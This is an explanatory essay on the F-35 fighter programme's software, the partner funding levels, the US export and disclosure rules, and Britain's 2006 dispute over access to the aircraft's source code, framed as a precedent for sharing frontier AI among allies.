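# F-35 partner levels, the dispute over the aircraft's source code, and what they suggest for sharing frontier AI among allies

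## What the F-35 programme is and what its software does

The F-35 Lightning II, or Joint Strike Fighter, is a single-seat, single-engine stealth aircraft for attacking targets in the air, on land and at sea. The United States developed it with money from eight allied states, and the American company Lockheed Martin builds it. None of the eight received the aircraft's full source code, the human-readable text that programmers need to understand and change software. Britain, the largest contributor of the eight, threatened to leave the programme over this. The dispute is a precedent for the newer problem of how allies might share the use of a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable of its time, while one state or company keeps its core.

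The aircraft comes in three variants. The F-35A uses ordinary runways. The F-35B takes off over a short distance and lands vertically, so it can replace the Harrier jump jets of Britain and the US Marine Corps. The F-35C flies from aircraft carriers with catapults. One programme covers all three because Congress ordered a merger in 1994 to avoid paying for separate designs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020). The requirement was for 70 to 90 per cent commonality between the variants, but a later head of the programme put the real figure at 20 to 25 per cent. The US services had received 812 aircraft by the end of September 2025, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter in the annual report of the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E).

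The nine founding states were the United States, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway. Each of the eight allies held one of three partner levels, depending on how much it paid. The F-35 Joint Program Office no longer lists Turkey as a partner. Ten other states, including Israel, Japan and Germany, have signed to buy the aircraft through the US government without being partners. The Joint Program Office manages the aircraft throughout its life for all these users, but it is an American body. The US Air Force and Navy run it jointly, and it represents the US government under the partners' production agreement.

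Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor, so it answers to the government for the whole aircraft and subcontracts parts of the work. According to slides from Lockheed Martin (2006), the company kept system integration, the logistics system and the main groups of on-board software for itself. Northrop Grumman, another American firm, was responsible for the radar and some of the software. BAE Systems, a British company, was responsible for the flight control computer and the electronic warfare system, which detects and jams enemy radars. A company from a partner state therefore helped build some of the most sensitive parts of the aircraft, but this did not entitle that state's government to the code.

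### Why so much of the aircraft is software

The F-35's computers combine data from the aircraft's sensors, a process engineers call sensor fusion. In older fighters, the pilot had to compare separate radar and warning-receiver displays to work out whether both showed the same enemy. When an enemy switches on a new type of air-defence radar, the F-35's antennas pick up its pulses. Software measures their frequency, timing and direction, compares them with data from the other sensors, and draws a single symbol on the pilot's helmet visor. The Congressional Research Service describes this integration of sensors and weapons as the feature the aircraft's backers advertise most, and notes that it depends mainly on software.

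Flying the aircraft takes software too. The pilot's stick sends a signal to a computer, which calculates how far to move each control surface. In a vertical landing, the F-35B's computers must also balance the engine's thrust against that of a separate lift fan. Software is also needed to release weapons. Before a missile leaves the internal bay, the software has to pass it a target, open the doors and check that the launch is safe.

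An F-35's fighting power depends on which version of the software it carries. Lockheed released the early software in blocks, each adding abilities to the last. Block 1 was enough for training, Block 2 first allowed the aircraft to use weapons in combat, and Block 3 was to bring full sensor fusion and more weapons. In a recent upgrade, new aircraft with better computers arrived before their software was stable, so the programme gave them a cut-down version with some existing combat functions switched off. DOT&E counted 158 aircraft with the new computers by September 2025 and wrote that the US services had not yet received one that was combat-capable.

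### Source code, executable software, mission data and logistics data

Public argument about "the F-35's code" tends to merge four things that different people write and that give their holders different powers.

The rest of the F-35's on-board software derives from its source code. Programmers at Lockheed and its suppliers write this code mostly in C and C++, with some older Ada code carried over from the F-22 fighter, as Military & Aerospace Electronics (2013) reported. Lockheed published its C++ rules for safety-critical software in the 2000s, but the code itself is not public. Whoever holds the source code can read how the software decides that a stream of pulses comes from one radar rather than two, rewrite that routine, and build a new version. If a new enemy radar behaves in a way the programmers never expected, someone with the source code has to change the routine.

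A partner with a full copy of the source code would still need engineers who knew it, laboratories and test aircraft to change it safely. The programme's own record is the best evidence of how hard that is. Lockheed planned three iterations of software version 30R08 and had needed at least thirteen by late 2025. The version had its first test flight in December 2021 and was due to reach squadrons in March 2023, but it was still not in service at the end of September 2025. DOT&E recorded that testers filed 17 deficiency reports against it in a single year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. The US military has itself relied on Lockheed for this work. An agreement between the company and the F-35 Joint Program Office opened the way for Air Force and Navy programmers to help maintain the on-board software.

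A compiler turns source code into executable software, which the aircraft's computers run. Lockheed's teams build each version, and ground crews load it. An air force that has only the executable software can fly the aircraft, fire its weapons and discover its faults. It may learn quickly, for example, that the aircraft misreads a new radar's signal, but it cannot readily correct the program, because the executable form lacks the names, comments and structure that make source code intelligible. The operational test team includes British and Australian members as well as Americans, and it sends its reports to the contractor's developers, who make the repairs.

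The aircraft's software often does not have to change when a new radar appears, because information about particular radars is stored separately, in mission data files that crews load before flight. According to DOT&E, these files work with the software to set what the sensors search for and to identify what they detect, including friendly and enemy radar signals. The US Reprogramming Laboratory, a government laboratory, writes the files for American aircraft, and partners have their own laboratories or share one. Someone who can write mission data can add the new radar's frequencies and pulse patterns to the library, and the aircraft can identify the radar once the updated files are loaded.

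A mission data file can describe a radar only by properties that the software already measures. Suppose the new radar differs from a known one only in some rapid variation within each pulse, which the software ignores. No entry in the file could distinguish the two. Programmers would first have to change the source code so that the software measured the variation, and the laboratory would then have to supply the values to look for. New code and data are not always enough, because some electronic warfare capabilities now in development depend on new hardware, which DOT&E expects only on aircraft from the nineteenth production lot onwards.

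Mission data is also hard to produce. DOT&E criticised the American laboratory for its cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware, and found that it lacked the equipment to test its files fully against current and future threats. If the best-funded user struggled to write good files, the value of a right to write them depends on how capable the user's laboratory is.

Logistics data cover the health and use of the aircraft, including the faults and wear that the aircraft record and the repairs and replacements that maintenance crews log. Lockheed built ALIS, the first system for handling these data, and the programme is replacing it with ODIN. Servers at each squadron process the records to find faults and track how much life each aircraft's parts have left, and they also support flight operations. According to DOT&E, the squadron's applications work fully only while they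 exchange data with the higher levels of the network. A commander can use logistics data to see how many aircraft have a working electronic warfare system on the day the new radar appears, but the data will not help those aircraft recognise it. Because the records leave the squadron, partners worry about who else can see how their fleets fly and break down.

### How large the software is

Accounts of the dispute repeatedly cite two figures for the size of the F-35's software, about 8 million lines of code and 18.8 million. The smaller figure counts only the code that runs on board the aircraft. The larger is the planned total in the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for December 2009, which put the work at about 80 per cent complete. Lockheed's 2006 slides gave a similar total, 19 million lines, which covered software on the aircraft, laboratory simulations, user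 training and logistics.

Both numbers changed during development. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in June 2012 that the total had passed 24 million lines, with 9.5 million on board. That was about three times as much on-board code as the F-22 has and six times as much as the F/A-18E/F, the US Navy's main fighter of the time. But a chart in the same report put the airborne software at 6.9 million lines in December 2011 and the ground software at 4.8 million, most likely because it used different counting rules, perhaps for reused code. AIN's *Lockheed Martin Answers Critics Of F-35 Program* (2012) gave Lockheed's own count of 9.3 million lines for the block then in testing, of which 87 per cent was already flying. That is about 8.1 million lines in the air, so "8 million on board" was a fair round number for that year.

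The number of lines of code is a poor measure of what a partner would gain from access. A short routine that sorts radar pulses may matter more to an air force than several million lines of training software, and the United States guards that kind of code most closely.

### Who decides what a partner may see

A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between governments, here between defence ministries, on who pays, who does what and who may use the results. The F-35 partners worked under one for development, dating from January 2001, and another for production, sustainment and later upgrades, in effect from 31 December 2006. A smaller memorandum, published in the Department of State's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2014), shows how such agreements handle information. In it, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia agreed in 2014 to test the aircraft together.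 It defines "information" broadly enough to cover computer software and data on threats. But the partners' staff could take part only within US disclosure laws and policies, and their governments would receive the American test report on similar terms. The United States would therefore decide, item by item, what the partners' staff could see.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules under the Arms Export Control Act, apply on top of any such agreement. They require a licence or other authorisation before anyone exports military technology or technical data. Showing controlled data to a foreigner or discussing it with one counts as an export, even inside the United States, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University's training text for American officials, *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*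 (2024). A British engineer who read the radar-sorting routine on a screen in Texas would have received an export. The recipient state must also promise to protect what it receives about as well as the United States does, and not to pass it on or use it for anything other than the agreed purpose without Washington's consent.

The United States has loosened these rules for its closest allies, with limited effect on the F-35. Since September 2024, an exemption has let approved British and Australian organisations receive many military items without a licence. During the drafting, one commenter asked the State Department to exempt programmes such as the F-35 from the list of technologies that still need a licence. The department refused because it considered licence review an important means of oversight, but it dropped a draft entry that restricted certain source code (Federal Register, 2024).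 The list, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* in the Code of Federal Regulations, names the F-22 and not the F-35, but it excludes several kinds of classified electronic warfare equipment from the exemption, on any aircraft. The final rule (Federal Register, 2025) also limits the exemption to transfers that rely on ITAR for their authority, and many cooperative programmes under memorandums rely on other powers.

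Classified material must also satisfy the National Disclosure Policy. Its core document, NDP-1, has a secret annex that sets the highest level of classified military information each country may receive in each category. These limits do not authorise any release by themselves. Officials decide each case against five conditions, which the Defense Security Cooperation University lists. The release must fit US foreign policy and security aims, and compromise of the information must not pose an unreasonable risk to the American military position. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The United States must gain at least as much as the information is worth, and officials may release only what the purpose requires. This last condition is relevant to the four-part distinction above. If the purpose is to recognise a new radar, and a mission data file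 is enough to do that, the condition does not support releasing source code as well.

The National Disclosure Policy affects the aircraft itself as well as the paperwork. A U.S. Air Force budget document calls for the variants to have as much in common as the policy allows, and Lockheed's 2006 slides include a category of customer-specific software. A refusal is not final, because an interagency committee can grant exceptions, as can the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary acting alone. A partner cannot apply to the committee directly and needs one of its members to sponsor the request, normally the U.S. military service that developed the weapon.

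## What each partner level paid for and received, 1995 to 2006

Britain joined the programme, then called Joint Advanced Strike Technology, on 20 December 1995, before the United States had chosen a design or the companies that would compete to build the aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense announced that Britain would pay $200 million towards a phase with a target cost of $2 billion. In that phase, which ran from 1997 to 2001, Boeing and Lockheed Martin each built and flew two demonstration aircraft. Britain wanted a replacement for the Royal Navy's Sea Harriers, and it brought 35 years of experience with jets that land vertically. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2006 that Congress had ordered an American research project on such aircraft to be merged into the programme, which opened the way for Britain to join.

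On the day the agreement was signed, British defence minister James Arbuthnot told Parliament that it offered significant opportunities to British industry (Hansard, 1995). Paying so early also gave Britain a say in what the aircraft would have to do. Eleven months later, Arbuthnot reported that Britain had contributed to the requirement that the competing companies would have to meet (Hansard, 1996).

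Other allies came later and paid much less. The aviation journalist Lopez reported that Craig Steidle, the American admiral who ran the programme, had created four levels of foreign participation. The Netherlands and Norway signed in April 1997 as "associate partners", and Denmark followed in September. Together the three paid about $32 million. According to Flight International, they could assess whether the aircraft would meet their needs but had no role in deciding its design. Canada paid $10 million in 1998 to observe how the Americans managed the programme. Turkey paid $6.2 million to enter as a Foreign Military Sales customer, which Lewis described as similar to a category recently created for Singapore.

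### The three levels of the development phase

New agreements covered the development phase, in which the winning company would turn its demonstrator into an aircraft fit for production. Each partner signed a common framework memorandum and a supplement with its own terms. Britain signed first, in January 2001, because it had to sign to have a role in choosing between Boeing and Lockheed Martin, FlightGlobal reported. Lockheed won that October, and the other seven allies joined in 2002.

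The United States wanted these signatures badly, for both financial and political reasons. The programme office had budgeted for partners to pay 17 per cent of the main airframe and engine contracts, up to $4 billion, according to FlightGlobal. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service thought that foreign participation also made it much harder for Congress or the administration to cancel the aircraft.

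In March 2002, Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told reporters that Britain had contributed $2 billion as a Level I partner, that Level II cost $800 million to $1 billion, and that Level III cost about $150 million (Kozaryn, *Joint Strike Fighter Attracts More Partners*, 2002). GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) gives the fullest account of what governments then agreed to pay. The table shows its figures for cash contributions and expected aircraft purchases, and the last column divides each partner's contribution by the number of aircraft it expected to buy.

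| Country | Level | Contribution ($ million) | Share of development cost (%) | Planned aircraft | Share of aircraft (%) | Contribution per aircraft ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | 2,056 | 6.2 | 150 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 3.1 | 131 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 2.4 | 85 | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 0.5 | 100 | 3.2 | 1.75 |
| Australia | III | 144 | 0.4 | 100 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
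| Norway | III | 122 | 0.4 | 48 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Denmark | III | 110 | 0.3 | 48 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Canada | III | 100 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| All partners | | 4,535 | 13.7 | 722 | 22.8 | 6.3 |
| United States | | 28,565 | 86.3 | 2,443 | 77.2 | 11.7 |

Some states also contributed in kind. Denmark committed $125 million in total, of which $15 million was for the use of an F-16 in flight tests and of NATO command equipment in a study. Canada committed $150 million, of which $100 million was cash.

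Britain paid $2,056 million towards development and planned to fly 150 aircraft, which comes to about $13.7 million per aircraft. The equivalent figures are $11.7 million for the United States and $1.75 million for Turkey, which Washington later removed from the programme. Britain was therefore paying more per planned aircraft than the United States, and almost eight times as much as Turkey. If Britain had wanted only access to the aircraft, Level III would have been a far better deal.

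The comparison is rough because the planned numbers were not orders. British officials told GAO that 150 was a planning assumption. The Netherlands cut its plan from 85 aircraft to 37 in 2014, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit, which raises its $800 million contribution to $21.6 million per aircraft. By then the levels no longer determined how much each partner paid, because under the 2006 production memorandum partners shared costs in proportion to the number of aircraft they planned to buy.

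### Missed targets and a fixed bill

No partner paid as much as the United States had wanted. It wanted Britain to pay about 10 per cent of development costs, or $2.5 billion. Britain did not have the money, and the Pentagon accepted $2.056 billion in return for concessions on the disposal of project equipment and on sales and transfers to other countries. Negotiators then lowered the targets for the other allies in proportion. Italy paid half as much as Britain, which was 82 per cent of its original target, the same fraction as Britain. The Netherlands had the same original target as Italy and paid only 64 per cent of it, but still became a Level II partner. The Pentagon had hoped for $250 million to $500 million from each Level III state, but none promised more than Turkey's $175 million.

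The partners' contributions were also fixed. The expected cost of the development phase rose from $21.2 billion in 1996 to $33.1 billion in 2003, and the partners paid none of the increase. Programme officials told GAO that the increase came from changes the Pentagon had directed, which were unrelated to anything partners had done or requested. The agreements did not require partners to share overruns in any case, and the United States could not raise a partner's contribution without that partner's consent.

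The 10 per cent target implies that negotiators expected a total of about $25 billion. Britain's payment was about 8 per cent of that, the share the Congressional Research Service gave, but only 6.2 per cent of the 2003 total, which included the overrun. On a $25 billion programme, the American share would have been about $8.4 million per aircraft, so Britain's premium per aircraft over the United States was much larger when it signed than the table shows.

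Although a partner's contribution was fixed, it still had to pay for any requirement that it alone had, such as fitting a weapon that nobody else wanted. If it refused to share costs that the Americans considered legitimate, the Americans could recover the money in the production negotiations by reducing its income from later sales, or exclude it from the next phase. The Pentagon also tended to respond to overruns by delaying aircraft, buying fewer or reducing their abilities, and its partners had little control over these decisions. Delays were a risk for Britain, which was planning an aircraft carrier for 2012 that depended on the F-35 arriving on time.

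### Posts, influence and money back

The most visible return on a partner's contribution was staff posts in the programme office. Britain had ten, including the deputy head of the systems engineering team. Italy had five, the Netherlands three, and each Level III state one. A national deputy represented each partner in the office. The British deputy worked at director level and reported to the head of the programme, while the others reported to the director for international affairs. Each Level III state's only staff member served as its national deputy and also sat on the team for command and communications systems.

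Britain helped set the aircraft's requirements and decide which capabilities to give up to save money, so the programme's main requirements document included British military needs. Level III states had no direct vote on requirements, according to GAO, but every partner had a seat on an executive committee that reviewed progress and compliance with the financial terms.

A state's partner level also determined how it could use the programme data it received. Britain could use the data to design, develop, manufacture, operate and support any version of the aircraft. Italy's defence ministry could do the same for the runway and vertical-landing versions, and the Netherlands for the runway version and its existing F-16s. Level III states could use the data only for work under the development agreements. Britain's right looks broad enough to cover modifying the aircraft, but it applied only to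 data that the United States had agreed to release.

Partners would receive the financial benefits later, when the aircraft went on sale. The United States can charge foreign buyers for part of the one-off cost of research and development. It waived this charge for Britain, Italy and the Netherlands, but promised the Level III states only to consider a waiver. States outside the partnership would pay a levy on their aircraft, and the partners would share the proceeds according to their contributions. The Pentagon thought that these states might buy another 1,500 to 3,000 aircraft, so the levies could have been valuable. It left the final terms of the levies to the production negotiations. Partners would also receive their aircraft before Foreign Military Sales customers. The Congressional Research Service considered the main benefit to be a strong American commitment to export the aircraft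 to partners.

### Competition for work

Companies from every partner state were to compete for F-35 subcontracts, mostly from Lockheed Martin, and no partner level guaranteed a share of the work. In many earlier joint programmes, each country's companies received contracts in proportion to what their government had paid. This often raised costs, because it sent work to companies that were not the cheapest or best. On the F-35, a British company could lose to a Danish one even though Britain had paid more than sixteen times as much as Denmark.

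Lockheed made exceptions to the rule. It signed agreements with some governments and suppliers that listed the contracts they could bid for and their potential value. In at least one case, it promised a foreign company enough work to cover a major part of its home country's expected return. Pentagon officials admitted to GAO that these agreements departed from competition, but said that certain governments could not have won political support without them. The chairman of the Dutch aerospace industry's association said in 2002 that its members had been promised $250 million in development work and as much as $10 billion over the life of the programme, according to FlightGlobal's *JPO issues mid-July deadline to commit to programme*.

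A Pentagon study in June 2003 estimated that partners would earn between $5 and $40 in revenue for every dollar they invested. The Pentagon was trying to keep them in the programme, and several were unconvinced. Norwegian officials threatened to withdraw, and in January 2003 Norway signed an industrial agreement with the makers of the rival Eurofighter. By the end of 2004, Danish companies had reportedly considered leaving, and Italian and Turkish defence officials had threatened to reduce their investment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The partners had some leverage because most of their agreements allowed them to leave the development phase if their industry did not receive satisfactory work.

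Export controls made it harder for companies in partner states to compete on equal terms with American ones. The programme needed more than 400 export authorisations in the concept phase, and officials expected over 1,000 in the development phase. One partner complained to GAO that some of its companies could not get a licence in time to bid, and that some American companies avoided foreign suppliers because of the paperwork. The State Department responded with a single authorisation that let Lockheed and other American companies share certain technical data with more than 200 suppliers in partner states. It did not cover classified information, or sensitive unclassified information in areas such as stealth, radar and propulsion.

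### Access to information

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *The phases of the JSF programme* lists technology transfer, money and subcontracts among the things that distinguished the levels. GAO's account of daily work in the programme office suggests that technology transfer differed less between levels than this implies. Partner staff of every level had equal access to most of the material in a database of unclassified information, which held most of the programme's documents. This was an improvement on the concept phase, when they had received data only for their own country's projects, through a paper process that required senior managers' approval.

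A higher level still helped indirectly, because it gave a partner more staff. Some documents were open only to the team that produced them, and Britain's ten staff could sit on more teams than Denmark's one. Staff could ask other teams for documents, but a team could share them only if the rules allowed their release to that person's country. Some files were open only to Americans. Lockheed kept its own documents in a separate library, where the National Disclosure Policy and the company's export agreements limited what partners could see.

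A British officer and a Danish officer could probably both open the programme's unclassified test schedule at their desks. Their access to a classified file on the aircraft's stealth coating would depend on what the United States was willing to release to each country. Britain might well get more, because of its close military relationship with the United States, but the $2 billion it paid did not entitle it to the file.

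Allied participation put pressure on the disclosure rules. A separate version for partners would have cost more to develop, so in some cases the programme requested exceptions to the National Disclosure Policy. Some Pentagon officials confirmed to GAO that the programme's goals had influenced decisions about technology transfer. GAO treated this as a risk to American security, since pressure to meet a schedule could lead to careless reviews.

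Partners had to commit their money before they knew exactly what they would get. Lockheed was due to deliver a specification for the partners' version of the aircraft in March 2003, after all eight had joined, but postponed it to August. Several partners also told GAO that they needed technical data to plan their own maintenance and support. They had recorded this aim in formal letters exchanged with the United States, separate from the memorandums. One was already worried about how slowly the information was coming.

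Israel and Singapore bought a much smaller package as security cooperation participants, for which each was to pay about $50 million over two phases. Neither had a national deputy or any staff in the programme office. They received updates on the aircraft's design and testing, an assessment of whether it met their requirements, and studies of how to add systems or features of their own. They could ask to buy a version of the aircraft and would have some priority in delivery. The main advantage of Level III was having staff in the office. Denmark, which contributed $125 million in cash and equipment, had an official there who could search the database every day, while Israel had to rely on what the Americans sent.

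### Votes in the operational tests

Customers, rather than the manufacturer, run operational tests to check whether an aircraft works in realistic combat conditions. The F-35 partners arranged theirs under a separate agreement, which is a second example of how money and rank translated into influence. The U.S. Department of Defense's original *JSF IOT&E MOU* covered only the United States and Britain and refers to a test plan of October 2006. Britain was to contribute $35.97 million and two aircraft, and the United States $359.7 million and eighteen aircraft.

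An American general chaired the executive committee that supervised the tests. The committee had two American voting members, one British voting member and a non-voting American adviser. Britain's vote was not a veto, because if the committee could not settle a question in time, the tests would continue under their American director while discussions went on.

Italy and the Netherlands negotiated a place in the tests in 2008. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Amendment Number 1 to the JSF IOT&E MOU*, each would pay $30 million and bring two aircraft, but their delegates to the executive committee would have no vote. Britain was paying only a fifth more than either of them, so price alone does not explain why it had a vote and they did not. Its position as the sole Level I partner and as a founder of the test agreement probably mattered more. The amendment did give each of the four states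 one seat on a new board that would oversee how their forces operated the aircraft together, and that board decided by consensus.

Italy never took up its place. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Letter to Parliament* (2008) reported that Italy's new government wanted to cut spending. A second amendment removed Italy from the agreement. The Netherlands stayed, and its government put the total cost at €275 million. Taking part was still worthwhile without a vote, because the alternative was a national test programme. According to FlightGlobal, the Dutch government estimated that a national programme would require ten aircraft and another €200 million to rent airspace, and would delay the F-35's entry into service by two years.

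The same rules for information applied to all participants, whatever their voting rights. They would receive test results free of charge and could use them for future work on any version of the aircraft, within the usual disclosure limits. The terms were stricter for information from outside the tests. The state that held it would decide whether it was necessary or useful for testing, and could still refuse on disclosure grounds. Lockheed wrote the aircraft's source code under the development contract, so the code would most likely have been in this category. If British testers had wanted to read it to trace a fault, the United States would have decided whether they needed to. The 2008 amendment required the United States to consult the requesting state before deciding, but the United States still made the decision. The agreement barred participants from taking any dispute to a court or tribunal.

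## Britain's demand for source code and the 2006 settlement

Britain's right to modify the F-35 covered only data that the United States agreed to release, so it was unclear whether Britain would receive enough to run its own fleet. The dispute became public in 2006 and officially ended on 12 December that year, when Britain signed the production memorandum. Neither government published a promise that Britain would receive the source code.

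### The failed exemption from export licensing

Britain first sought looser rules for all its defence trade with the United States. In 2000 the Clinton administration offered Britain and Australia an exemption from ITAR licences for most unclassified equipment and data, similar to Canada's. Congress responded that year with a law limiting new exemptions to countries with a binding agreement to control their exports about as strictly as the United States did. British and American negotiators finished a text in 2003, but it fell short of that standard, so the Bush administration had to ask Congress for a waiver.

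Two Republican House committee chairmen, Henry Hyde of International Relations and Duncan Hunter of Armed Services, led the opposition. They feared that American technology would leak through Britain to other countries, especially China. The European Union was then debating whether to lift its arms embargo on China, which helped their case. Congress told officials to process British licence applications faster but did not grant the waiver, and the administration gave up in late 2005.

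The exemption would have let a British company making, say, fuel-system parts for the F-35 see American drawings without waiting for a licence. It would not have given Britain source code, because an exemption lets an American exporter share something without asking the State Department but does not oblige anyone to share. Classified material would still have been subject to the National Disclosure Policy. The exemption's failure showed British ministers how little they could expect from a general change in the rules. Even with British troops fighting beside Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress did not trust British export controls enough to relax American ones, so a specific promise about the F-35 looked like the better prospect.

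### What Britain asked for

In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, took the complaint to Washington. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee, and then reporters, that Britain would not be able to buy the F-35 unless it received the technology to operate the aircraft on its own terms. He also complained that the Pentagon wanted to cancel the F136, an alternative engine that General Electric was developing with the British company Rolls-Royce. Congress sided with Britain on the engine and acted several times to keep it in development, according to *F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program*, a Congressional Research Service report (Murch and Bolkcom, 2007).

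The threat to leave was serious for the Americans because the F-35 was a test of whether they could build weapons with allies. In a report that month on how the programme handled technology transfer, GAO (2006) described the F-35 as the Pentagon's largest experiment in developing and producing a major weapon with international partners, at an estimated cost of more than $250 billion.

Press reports then and since have usually said that Drayson demanded the aircraft's "source code" or "software codes". Ministers tended to describe what they wanted Britain to be able to do. Des Browne, the defence secretary, told the Commons Defence Committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft without "operational sovereignty", according to politics.co.uk's *Ministers urged to renege on US aircraft deal*. The term means that Britain can operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft as it chooses.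 The committee wanted the United States to disclose all the technical information Britain needed to operate the aircraft independently, DefenceTalk reported. Such a demand covers more than software. Britain was worried about access to stealth technology as well as avionics, the aircraft's electronic systems, because it would need these to sustain and modify its aircraft, according to Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006).

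British negotiators may still have asked for source code in private. An air force would struggle to upgrade its aircraft on its own without the code.

Britain wanted the source code for practical reasons. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Ministry of Defence was buying and modifying equipment through a fast-track process for urgent operational requirements. Without it, if a software fault made British F-35s misread a radar in combat, Britain would have to ask the programme to fix the fault, then wait while American officials weighed the request against those of three US services and seven other partners. The wait could be long, as the later delays to software version 30R08 show.

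Weapons raised a similar problem. Britain wanted its F-35s to carry ASRAAM, a British short-range air-to-air missile that the United States does not use. Because the aircraft's software controls weapons release, later improvements to the missile might require changes to that software. American programmers would have had little reason to prioritize those changes.

British authorities also had to certify the F-35 as airworthy before squadrons could use it freely. Because the aircraft relies on computers to stay in the air, this meant checking its software. Britain had already had trouble doing this with eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters, which it ordered from Boeing in 1995 without securing the software access it needed to prove their cockpit systems safe. In 2006, years after delivery, they were still out of service. Repairs raise the same issue, because engineers who fit a different component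 need to know that the software will still behave correctly with it.

A full copy of the source code would have helped with all these needs, but lesser arrangements might have been enough for some of them. For instance, British safety inspectors could have read the relevant code at Lockheed's offices, and Lockheed could have promised by contract to integrate a missile by a certain date. The term "operational sovereignty" was loose enough to cover such arrangements. That made it easier for Washington to accept, but it also allowed the two governments to agree on the term while disagreeing about what it required.

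### The Bush-Blair statement of May 2006

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced an agreement in principle on 26 May 2006, about ten weeks after Drayson's warning. It took up three sentences of the White House's *Joint Statement by President Bush and Prime Minister Blair* (2006), a short statement on defence cooperation. The two governments agreed that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft, such that Britain "retains operational sovereignty". They also agreed to protect sensitive technologies in the programme, and said they were still working out the details. The statement does not mention source code or any other software.

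"Operate" and "employ" caused the least difficulty. Britain wanted to fly the aircraft and use its weapons without American permission for each mission, and the United States could agree to that without releasing any code. "Maintain" was harder. Much maintenance needs only manuals, tools and spare parts, but work on the stealth coating or the radar requires data that the United States guards closely.

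The two sides could differ most over the word "upgrade". A British official could argue that the statement gives Britain the ability to upgrade the aircraft, which seems to mean that British engineers will be able to change it. An American official could reply that a country has upgraded its aircraft if it chooses, pays for and installs an upgrade, even if Lockheed wrote all the new software. Airlines often upgrade their airliners this way.

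The promise to protect sensitive technologies makes the American reading more plausible. Few parts of the F-35 are more sensitive than the code that sorts radar signals, and one way to protect that code is to give it to nobody. But the promise also fits the British reading. Both governments made it, and Britain could take its own commitment to mean that it would protect any sensitive technology it received, which would make little sense if it were to receive none.

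The word "retains" also supports the British case slightly, because it implies that Britain already had sovereignty over its combat aircraft and would keep it after buying the F-35. The natural comparison is with the Harrier, which British industry could modify itself. By that standard, Britain would lose some sovereignty if it could only order upgrades from Lockheed.

On either reading, the statement was a weak commitment. It was a press release rather than a treaty, and it set no deadline, listed no information that Britain would receive and provided no way to settle a disagreement. The official Public Papers of the Presidents reprinted it as *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2006), with a note that the editors had no original to check the text against.

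In October, Congress used that year's defence authorisation act to advise the secretary of defense to share technology with Britain in a way consistent with the national security interests of both countries. The Pentagon remained free to decide what those interests allowed. Murch and Bolkcom interpreted the advice as a response to British frustration.

### "Plan B" and the signature

The details were still unsettled when the House of Commons Defence Committee published *Defence Procurement 2006* (HC 56) on 8 December. The cross-party committee recommended that Britain refuse to sign the production memorandum unless the United States provided the necessary guarantees by the end of the year. Without them, the committee said, the Ministry of Defence should move most of its effort and money on the programme into a "Plan B" to make another aircraft available. Britain had spent £560 million on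 the F-35 by the end of March, Flight International reported. Browne had told the committee that he was optimistic about a deal, but the committee noted that its American sources were less positive.

Drayson signed four days later at a Pentagon ceremony with Gordon England, the deputy secretary of defense. The aircraft's first flight was due that week (Garamone, 2006, *Canada, Australia, U.K. Sign Joint Strike Fighter Agreements*). Drayson said he had received the assurances he needed on technology transfer, and that Britain would have an unbroken chain of command for its aircraft without having to include an American. That settles part of what "operate" and "employ" mean, but an air force can have full command of its aircraft and still be unable to change their software.

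The assurances may have been substantial, but Drayson did not describe them publicly in enough detail for outsiders to check. The committee had asked for guarantees before Britain signed, but it had to rely on his word that he had them. It published the government's formal response to HC 56 on 26 February 2007, eleven weeks after the signing.

Drayson did not drop the threat entirely, telling reporters at the signing that buying the F-35 was "Plan A" but that Britain was right to have a Plan B. DefenceTalk named two possibilities, a carrier-based version of the Eurofighter Typhoon and the French Rafale. Neither was an easy substitute, because nobody had built a naval Typhoon, and the Rafale needs a catapult to take off from a carrier and arresting wires to land, while Britain had planned its new ships around an aircraft that lands vertically. Washington could reasonably doubt that Britain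 would carry out the threat but could not rule it out.

### Costs, votes and the end of the levels

The 2006 production memorandum governs a phase that *Canada, Democracy and the F-35* (Williams, 2012) dates from 2007 to 2046. Alan Williams, the Canadian official who signed the country's development agreement in 2002, later became a prominent critic of Canada's decision to buy the aircraft.

Britain was one of the earlier signatories. The Netherlands, Canada and Australia had also signed by the end of 12 December, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, U.K. sign next stage Joint Strike Fighter agreement*. The other four partners signed between 25 January and 27 February 2007, after the memorandum had taken effect.

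The published edition, the U.S. Department of State's *Defense : Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2013), includes annexes. Before the signing, Lockheed executive Tom Burbage told Aviation International News to expect country-specific annexes, which would have been a natural place to list the information Britain would receive. No such British annex appears to be public, nor does any side letter about source code.

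Murch and Bolkcom explain that the three partner levels did not carry over into the new phase, and each partner's share of the costs now depended on its planned purchases. Britain then planned to buy 138 aircraft and Turkey 100, out of a total that Williams puts at 3,173 for all nine countries. Britain's share would therefore be about 4.3 per cent and Turkey's about 3.2 per cent. Britain would pay about 1.4 times as much as Turkey, down from almost twelve times as much in the development phase.

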